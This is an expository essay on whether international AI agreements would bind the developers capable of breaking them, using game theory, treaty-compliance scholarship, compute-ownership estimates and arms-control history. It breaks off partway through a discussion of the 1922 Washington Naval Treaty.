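# Whether AI Agreements Would Bind Anyone Capable of Breaking Them

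## What would it mean for an AI agreement to bind?

AI agreements are commitments between governments or between companies about how they will build, test or use AI systems. Those meant to limit the gravest dangers concern frontier developers, the few firms or state bodies able to train AI models that match or nearly match the best in existence. Because there are so few of these developers, an AI treaty could have a hundred members that all comply fully and still not change anything a frontier developer does.

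To bind anyone, an AI agreement has to hold back a capable party, meaning a state or firm that could otherwise do what the agreement forbids. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. If all 191 other members of the United Nations banned the training of very large models and fully complied, the ban would still cover less than a fifth of that computing power.

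### Compliance, effect and depth

A country with no large data centres could promise that nobody within its borders will train a model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations counted to measure training compute. It would comply perfectly from the start, because compliance means behaving as the agreement requires, whatever the reason. But the promise would have no effect, because effect is the difference between what the country does and what it would have done anyway. The agreement would also have no depth, which is how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would otherwise have done. An agreement is shallow if its members would have done nearly the same without it.

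A ban that rules out a developer's next model is deep whether or not the developer obeys it, but it has an effect only if the developer obeys. A member can also comply with an agreement that has no effect on its behaviour, as in the case of the country with no data centres, so a high rate of compliance can mislead.

The depth of a single agreement also varies from member to member. In the data behind its capabilities index, Epoch AI gives about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. Epoch labels both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP agreed early that year would have forbidden Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, making it a deep commitment for xAI and hardly a commitment at all for OpenAI. Nobody could have learned this from the text of the cap, because it depends on plans that developers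 seldom publish.

### Treaties and declarations

Diplomats use "binding" in a narrower, legal sense. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Each is then obliged to the others under international law to comply, and they may lawfully respond to a breach. A political declaration records what governments intend or support, so a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but does not break the law.

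Legal form is a poor guide to restraint, although a treaty is harder for the next government to drop quietly. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 was a treaty renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and Germany, Italy and Japan were all parties to it. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

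### The temptation to break a promise

There is no authority above the states to enforce either kind of agreement. The standard model of the resulting problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous line of AI work or to race. If both hold back, each gets an outcome worth 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although they could each have had 3 by holding back.

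A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs by itself. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for racing would cut the racer's payoff from 4 to 2, making holding back the better choice. No world government can impose that penalty, so it has to come from the other members. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must gain both by joining and by keeping it.

Frontier AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner must then live with a system it cannot control. Each side then does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race only if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which the parties need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. Which game two governments are in depends on what they believe about the technology. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes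 the competition between the United States and China as a race for a prize that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this and doubts the danger faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival that fears the danger more still has to plan for that government's incentive to race.

### From treaty to firm

A treaty places duties on states, but states mostly do not train frontier models. Chatham House notes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions. A treaty obligation therefore reaches a developer in steps. First, a state consents to the treaty. Its legislature or executive then turns the duty into domestic law, such as a licence requirement for training runs above a certain size. A regulator applies that law by requiring reports, inspecting sites and fining offenders. A firm has a reason to change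 its plans only after these steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way, since each member must extend the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies through its own criminal law.

Either a state or a firm can break an AI agreement. A state cheats if it ratifies the treaty but never passes the law to implement it, passes the law but tells the regulator not to enforce it, or runs the forbidden project in its own laboratory. A firm cheats its own state if it under-reports a training run or moves the work elsewhere while its government believes in good faith that it is keeping the treaty. These violations call for different remedies. Other governments can threaten a state that cheats, but a government deceived by its own company needs inspectors, because it wants to uncover the violation as much as its treaty partners do. Some cases fall between these, as when a government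 suspects a violation but prefers not to investigate.

Regulators are poorly placed to catch a firm that lies to them. Chatham House reports that most lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, cannot hire enough technical staff, and rely on developers' reports or voluntary access. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

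American export controls on AI chips suggest how well a domestic law on AI holds up when breaking it is profitable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Smugglers are not frontier developers, and crates of chips are easier to hide than a data centre, but the US government wanted to enforce its controls and a large number of chips still got through.

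It is also not obvious which state a developer answers to. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent capacity offshore. Up to three governments may therefore have some power over one training run: the developer's, the cloud company's, and that of the country where the data centre is located. This gives treaty drafters more points at which to impose controls, but also more places for a firm to go if it wants to escape them.

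### Who is capable in late 2026

The best public models come from three American companies. In November 2026 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave first place on a new benchmark of high-value professional work to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and reviewed Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 alongside it. Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, have computing power on a similar scale. Epoch AI estimates what each of the five was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

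| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so if the two counts are comparable, the five developers use a little over a third of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. The computing power they don't use matters for an agreement even now, because a party is capable if it could do what the agreement forbids, whether or not it is doing so. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power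 at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Two of these owners, Amazon and Microsoft, do not lead in models.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as the Chinese developers near the top of global rankings. They work with far less hardware than their American rivals. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

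The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in hardware, though estimates vary. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British government estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

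Some estimates of the gap are much smaller. China Daily, a state-run paper, relays a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, from 15% earlier in the year, and quotes a Tsinghua University dean who puts the lag at two to three months. Other scores suggest a larger gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's October model 55 points on an index that combines ten tests, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that in early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, about a sixth of their scores. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since a single American release can reopen a gap overnight. A percentage gap on one composite score is also a poor measure of a lag in months.

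The lag also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

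A lag of four to eight months fits most of the direct testing. With a lag that short, the list of parties capable of breaking an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids training runs above some very large size, capability depends on hardware, and the list is mostly American. If it forbids releasing models with some dangerous skill, a Chinese developer that lacks the skill today will probably have it within a year. Coverage, the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that falls under an agreement, also depends on how capacity is measured. An agreement covering only the United States would include 72% of the hardware but none of the developers following a few months behind.

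### Four questions

Whether an agreement binds a capable party comes down to four questions:

1. Is a capable party a member?
2. Must it depart from its planned course?
3. Would the other parties see a breach?
4. Would a breach cost more than it gains?

An agreement binds a developer only if the developer is capable of breaking it, would have to change its plans to comply, would be caught breaking it, and would face a penalty large enough to deter it. The country without data centres is a member in good standing, but it is not capable of breaking the agreement. OpenAI was capable of exceeding the imagined cap of 10^26, but had no plans that the cap would have changed. The parties to the Kellogg–Briand Pact saw Germany's breach in 1939, but had arranged no penalty large enough to deter it. Where a company could deceive its own government, the tests of detection and penalty should be applied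 to both the state and the company.

Verification is how other parties check that a member is complying, and the more likely it is to catch cheating, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from a secret training run. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to make cheating a bad bet. If they would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion. The penalty could be a fine, the loss of chips or customers, or a rival's decision to start racing again.

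Chatham House doubts that the United States and China would let an agreement get far enough to test any of this, because the United States can already regulate its companies at home and so has no incentive to constrain them by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Even if both joined, an agreement that required larger changes would be harder to enforce. The further a member must move from its planned course, the more it stands to gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty must be to deter it. An agreement that requires no change needs no inspectors or penalties, because its members have nothing to gain by breaking it.

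## Why can high compliance mean that a treaty asks for little?

States appear to keep most of the treaties they sign, even though other states rarely punish breaches. Scholars disagree about what this record shows, and Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, describes the modern debate as a contest between two schools. The managerial school holds that states break treaties mostly because the rules are unclear or they lack the means to comply, and that help and openness are the best remedy. The enforcement school holds that the record looks good because most agreements require little change, and that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. If the managerial school is right, the drafters of an AI agreement should focus on clear definitions, technical help and regular reporting. If the enforcement school is right, those measures will be enough for an agreement that requires little change,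 but not for one that would make a frontier developer cancel its next model.

### The managerial case

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and argue that it is reasonable. They assume this because they have not measured compliance and doubt that anyone could. They ask, for example, how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

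Part of their argument is that a government has too few officials to reconsider every commitment every month, so its ministries follow the existing rule until something important changes. An official who wants to break the rule has to win over colleagues who don't. States are also bound only by treaties they consent to, and the bargaining often takes years, inside governments as well as between them. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear the American position with nine other agencies and White House bodies. The resulting treaty usually suits the governments that sign it. Officials also feel obliged to follow the law, much as most citizens do, and they know that an act provokes more anger when it breaks a promise.

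Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes break treaties deliberately, but they think this is rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was serious doubt about whether an inconvenient commitment would be kept.

Most apparent breaches, they argue, have other causes. Often the rule is ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules for most world trade until 1995, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Because Washington had imposed no quota, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the treaty. Other governments lack the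 means to comply. A state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to write rules for power stations and cars, then find the engineers and inspectors to apply them. Many poor countries failed even to file the reports due under the Montreal Protocol on ozone because they didn't know how to collect the data. A state can also look like a violator while it is still on its way to complying, because industries can't replace their equipment overnight and conditions may change after signing.

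An AI agreement would produce many breaches that result from unclear rules and limited capacity. A cap on training compute, for example, has to specify whether the limit includes the computation used to refine a model after its main training. Many regulators lack the staff and computers to check the total either way.

Chayes and Chayes think a treaty can tolerate a good deal of noncompliance as long as its central bargain holds, much as most communities seem comfortable with traffic on American interstate highways averaging perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit. To keep noncompliance within bounds, they recommend better ways of settling what the rules mean, money and expertise for states that need them, and openness about what each state is doing. A state under suspicion then has to explain itself in one forum after another until it runs out of excuses. At that point it must either conform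 or openly defy the treaty, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and would keep them for the worst cases. But some of their own success stories involved threats. Japan accepted the 1989 ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and the treaty's other members threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto.

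### Easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and punishment rare, but dispute what this shows about cooperation. They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can keep its mistakes down by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music, she can't tell from the number of mistakes whether the cuts did any harm.

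Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break, so most existing treaties are ones that members find easy to keep. Compliance records therefore reflect a selection effect, because states choose which treaties to write and join. A state's perfect record of filing reports on its AI industry would be a poor guide to whether it would obey a limit on that industry.

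Chayes and Chayes describe the same mechanism, in which parties that doubt whether others will comply may refuse strict terms and settle for looser ones. They see the loose agreement as a possible first step towards a stricter one, while Downs and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that the compliance record shows what stricter agreements would need.

According to Chayes and Chayes, members of the whaling treaties kept fully to their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000) explains in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that for most of the treaties' history, the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway. He adds that the Soviet Union falsified its catch data and may have gone far over its quotas, so the reported compliance was partly false. States can also comply by accident.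 After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states met many of their environmental obligations perfectly because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less.

Rare punishment is just as hard to interpret as high compliance. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Punishment will therefore be rare whether penalties deter everyone or are irrelevant.

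Downs is also less willing to accept innocent explanations for breaches. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they couldn't agree on it, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse a breach. A shortage of inspectors partly reflects a government's decision about how many to hire. And if states usually respond to a breach by sending money and advice, the violator has less reason to comply quickly. A government that wanted its leading AI developer to evade a treaty could leave the regulator understaffed, and other governments would find it hard to tell whether it could have afforded more staff.

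### How much punishment a deep agreement needs

Downs and colleagues turn their argument into a model of trade between two states, each of which chooses a tariff in every period. Because domestic producers reward a government for protecting them, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can choose any tariff, so it can cheat a little or a lot. Without an agreement, both set tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty lowers both tariffs by the same amount. If either state cheats, both return to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods.

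This threat deters cheating more when states care more about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment, the harshest threat in the model, supports a cut of only 37.19 percent. Both states would gain from a bigger cut if both kept to it, but each would gain more by cheating than it would lose from the punishment. The 37.19 percent figure follows from the payoffs they assumed and is not an estimate for real trade.

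Small cuts are easy to sustain because, at 100 percent, each state already has the tariff it likes best given the other's. A state therefore loses almost nothing by cutting its tariff slightly and gains almost nothing by reversing the cut, while it benefits at once from its partner's equal cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The formula in the paper's appendix implies that the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut.

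The same reasoning gives a general condition. Call G the extra benefit that a party gets in the period when it cheats, and L what it loses in each period of punishment compared with continued cooperation. Suppose that the punishment starts one period after the breach and lasts for T periods. A loss one period ahead counts as δL today, a loss two periods ahead as δ²L, and so on, so the whole punishment counts as L × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T). Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by δ moves every term one place along, so subtracting δS from S leaves only δ − δ^(T+1). Dividing by 1 − δ gives:

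S = δ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if:

G ≤ L × S

S is the number of immediate losses that would hurt as much as the whole punishment. With δ = 0.95, S is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for endless punishment. With δ = 0.5, where each period counts half as much as the one before, S is only 1 even if the punishment never ends.

To deter cheating, a penalty has to outweigh what the cheater gains. That gain may be much larger than the victim's loss, so a penalty that only matched the harm could be too weak.

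In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to race, G is 1 (4 instead of 3) and L is 2 (1 instead of 3). With δ = 0.95, one period of renewed racing is enough to deter cheating, since it counts as a loss of 1.9. If racing alone were worth 10, G would be 7 and S would have to reach 3.5. That would take four periods of punishment with δ = 0.95, and with δ = 0.5 no punishment would be long enough.

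In a toy example with invented numbers, let d be the depth of a limit on frontier AI, from 0 for a limit that changes nothing to 1 for a complete stop to the work in question. Suppose that L = d, because members lose more when a deeper agreement collapses. Suppose also that G = 10d², so that the gain from cheating grows with the square of the depth, as in the tariff model. Cheating then brings no net gain if 10d² ≤ d × S. The deepest limit that punishment can support is therefore S/10, capped at 1.

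| Length of punishment | Deepest limit, δ = 0.95 | Deepest limit, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 5 periods | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 10 periods | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If members are patient, longer punishment supports a deeper agreement, and fifteen periods of punishment are enough to support a complete stop. If they are impatient, extra length hardly matters, because they give almost no weight to anything beyond the first few periods. An agreement among impatient members can be deepened only by making each period of punishment harsher or cheating less profitable.

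A race in which one breach could give a lasting lead resembles the impatient case, even if the governments are patient. Punishment deters a party only if it will still hurt when it comes. Suppose that in each period after a breach, the cheater has a 47% chance of getting so far ahead that nothing its rivals do can harm it. A loss one period ahead then counts for 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.5, of its full value, and a loss two periods ahead for the square of that, as if the discount factor had fallen from 0.95 to 0.5. A lasting lead also raises G, because the cheater keeps benefiting from it after the breach. And it weakens the most obvious punishment, because a rival that resumes racing from behind is less of a threat.

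It is uncertain whether a lead in frontier AI could put a country beyond punishment. The American lead over China, four to eight months on most direct tests, doesn't. This would change if AI systems sped up research so much that a small lead widened by itself. The threat of later punishment loses its force if a government merely believes that this is about to happen.

Patience can also delay agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) adds a round of bargaining before the enforcement game. States that expect to live under a deal for a long time care more about its terms, so they bargain harder and may hold out for better ones. The high discount factor that makes a deep AI limit enforceable could therefore keep governments arguing over who must give up what while the technology advances.

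### From GATT to the WTO

If the enforcement school is right, members should strengthen the penalties as they deepen an agreement. Downs and colleagues look for this pattern in trade, where the rules grew stricter over several decades. Under GATT, a government could take a complaint to a panel, but either side could veto the panel's report. Members used sanctions only once in GATT's history. Breaches were common, and few of them were misunderstandings. The United States restricted imports of sugar, Japan restricted beef and citrus fruit, and the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers. Governments committed these breaches mainly because domestic interest groups wanted them and rewarded politicians who helped.

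The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, removed many of the worst remaining barriers and created the World Trade Organization (WTO) to replace GATT. It also gave members much stronger means of enforcement. Panels now had to finish within eighteen months, and their reports took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the losing government neither dropped the offending practice nor offered compensation, the winner automatically got permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues conclude from the history of the negotiations that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheats. They see the same pattern in European integration, where member states strengthened the Court of Justice while taking on the commitments of the Maastricht Treaty.

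The sequence fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because GATT's members had already cut tariffs in successive rounds of talks while the formal penalties were weak. Informal penalties may have partly made up for that weakness, since between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT.

GATT's members may also have wanted weak penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that even a politician who favours free trade knows that, in a recession, a threatened industry will sometimes offer more support in return for protection than voters will withdraw. Such a politician will prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that breaking the rules is occasionally worthwhile. A government might want a similar way out of an AI agreement in case one of its laboratories came close to a breakthrough.

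The WTO's stronger system depended on its most powerful member. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the Appellate Body that the body could no longer hear new cases. A government that lost before a panel could then avoid a final ruling by appealing, since nobody could decide the appeal. The states that host the leading AI developers would probably have similar power over any body set up to judge them.

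Downs and his colleagues tested the link between depth and enforcement more systematically on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. They scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

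That is a strong association, but Downs himself calls the measure of depth crude. It records how far members' behaviour had changed since signing, so a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. The correlation may therefore arise because penalties make states obey, which would also support the enforcement school, rather than because states add penalties when they promise more. States may also add penalties to deep agreements without needing them. Testing this would require comparing equally deep agreements with and without penalties, but few deep agreements lack them. Some of the rare examples are in fishing, where eleven international commissions issued ambitious but weakly enforced rules, and compliance was poor for decades. Rich countries could have monitored their own fleets but saw little reason to restrain them while other countries' fleets ignored the limits.

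### When penalties matter less

The model applies only where somebody gains by cheating. In a coordination problem nobody does, because each party wants to follow the same rule as the others. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notice of nuclear accidents. Governments may quarrel over which rule to adopt, but once they adopt one they have no reason to break it. G is zero or negative, and the agreement holds without any punishment, however much it changes what governments do.

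A common format for reporting AI accidents would probably work this way. A limit on frontier training might too, if governments came to see the race as a stag hunt, because clear rules and openness would then give them most of the assurance they needed. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer in important areas of regulation than game theorists assume. They also admit that nobody can settle this directly, because governments' true preferences are hard to observe.

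Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Downs gives the example of a European commission on marine pollution that banned oil-based drilling fluids in new wells, a decision made much easier by the development of water-based substitutes. A change like this lowers the gain from cheating, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. In AI, a cheap and reliable way of controlling powerful systems might do the same if it removed the advantage of cutting corners on safety. Downs and colleagues still emphasize penalties because, they argue, governments know something about how to threaten one another but very little about how to change ideas or prices on purpose.

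Drawing on examples from the European Union and other international bodies, Tallberg argues that the two schools' remedies, help and penalties, work best together. The oil-tanker rules that replaced discharge limits in 1978 fit his view because they made breaches easy to see and let ports detain offending ships.

### The missing baseline

Nobody can observe what a treaty's members would have done without it, so its depth has to be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty's requirements with either the members' behaviour at the time of signing or the trend up to that point. In a field that grows as fast as AI, the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the largest training run has been growing fourfold each year, and governments agree to cap runs at twice its present size. The cap requires no cut from the present size, but compared with the trend it cuts the largest run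 by half after one year and by seven-eighths after two. The trend would overstate the cap's effect if developers were about to turn to smaller runs anyway, for instance because they had learned to get the same results from them. Similarly, anyone who had projected Soviet pollution forward from 1989 would have credited the environmental treaties with a deep cut that came from economic collapse.

This uncertainty also leaves room for circular reasoning. Whenever states keep a treaty that has no penalties, a supporter of the enforcement school can reply that the treaty must have been shallow, so no record of compliance could ever count against the theory. Downs and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating depth separately from compliance, but they come close to it when they discuss the arms treaties of the late Cold War. Those treaties required large cuts and had no enforcement provisions.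 Downs and colleagues accept that some may be real exceptions, but they also question how deep the cuts were, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

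## Have treaties changed what powerful states do?

Researchers can estimate what a treaty's members would have done without it by looking at similar states that stayed out. Political scientists have argued over this comparison for a monetary rule that states accepted at different times, so that in any given year some had accepted it and others hadn't. Arms treaties between great powers don't allow this comparison, because no state similar to the Soviet Union, for example, stayed out. For those treaties, the evidence comes from shipyards, missile counts, cancelled plans and defectors.

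### Constraint or screening?

Article VIII of the treaty that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) obliges a government to let people and firms obtain the foreign currency they need for imports, interest and other current payments. A government running out of dollars will be tempted to ration them instead. Under a transitional clause, new members could keep their existing restrictions for as long as they liked, but once they accepted Article VIII, they could not take the acceptance back. The IMF publishes data on members' restrictions, so a breach is easy to see, but it has seldom used its formal penalties.

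Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used records of 133 countries, covering an average of 20 years each, to test whether accepting Article VIII changed the probability that a country would restrict payments in a given year. She held constant the country's growth, reserves, balance of payments, swings in trade prices, borrowing from the IMF and the time since its last restrictions. In her model, a country under the transitional clause had an 87 percent chance of imposing restrictions, while an otherwise identical country that had accepted Article VIII had a 69 percent chance. This gap of 18 percentage points widened to about 27 two years after a country had last restricted payments, and almost vanished after six years.

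Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. Investors prefer countries that keep their word, so they punish a breach even if the IMF doesn't. Governments were more likely to comply if their neighbours did and if they respected the rule of law at home. Governments that borrowed from the IMF broke the rule more often, which suggests that the IMF was not using its loans to enforce it. Some rich countries also imposed restrictions after accepting Article VIII, including Britain from 1967 to 1971 and Italy from 1975 to 1982, though the IMF's board may have approved some of these restrictions.

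von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which run from 1967 to 1997. She pointed out that the IMF usually urged a government to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the last four years before they did so. The comparison is like a drug trial in which the patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the healthier ones choose it, they will look better afterwards even if the drug does nothing.

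Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure how committed a government is to open markets. Let μ stand for everything unmeasured that makes a state more likely to sign, and ε for everything unmeasured that makes it more likely to restrict payments. If governments that believe in open markets sign more often and restrict less often, μ and ε are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression leaves both out, so its estimate of the treaty's effect includes differences that existed before anyone signed.

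To correct for this, von Stein jointly estimated equations for signing, for restrictions among signatories and for restrictions among non-signatories. She allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to correlate with those on restrictions in each group. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, in the direction she had predicted. With the correction, signing cut the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens its members. Because qualifying is hard, governments that would not comply stay out, so investors can learn something about a government from its signature even though signing does little to restrain it.

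In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), published in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both affect which governments sign and constrain them afterward. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but their promise may later keep them from imposing restrictions in a crisis. The improvement before signing may also be partly an effect of the treaty, since a careful government will make sure it can keep a promise before making it.

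Simmons and Hopkins also objected that one variable in von Stein's signing equation perfectly identified which states had already signed. Estimates from such a model do not approach the true values, however much data is used. They then reran her model with the correlations fixed at zero, which removes the correction for selection. The estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a restriction, and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the passage of time.

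For their own estimate, they used matching. They took 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and searched 1,634 other periods for countries that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they included whether a country was open to foreign capital, belonged to the world trade system and was democratic. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases had a good match. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

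That interval includes von Stein's 13 points, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. But all three studies find an effect in the first year or two, so the promise itself probably changed some governments' behaviour for a while. It did so where breaches were public and investors could punish them without government action. Breaches of a limit on AI training would not be public, and investors could not punish them this way, unless the members arranged for it. If governments joined an AI agreement only once their developers already met its terms, comparing members with non-members would overstate the agreement's effect.

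### The wider record

Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto led a much broader review, published in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Hoffman told Nautilus that about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

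Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments win diplomatic credit for signing human rights treaties and face few consequences for ignoring them.

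Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. These results are only weak evidence against the managerial school, which relies heavily on openness, because states decide which treaties get penalties, and those treaties may differ from the others in ways that also affect how well they work.

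The review found the largest effects in studies that dated a treaty from its signing, much smaller ones in studies that used ratification, and none in studies that used entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work by socialising governments during negotiations. Screening could produce the same pattern, because states that change before signing will already have changed by the time the obligation begins.

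The security result has little bearing on the best-known arms treaties because Hoffman's team included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. "No measurable effect" also means only that the available studies could not detect an effect, not that there was none.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for the five strongest naval powers among the victors of the First World War. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, it also banned new capital ships for ten years. The United States gave up eleven it was already building and converted two more into aircraft carriers. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had just ordered, and Japan abandoned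 its plan for a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships.

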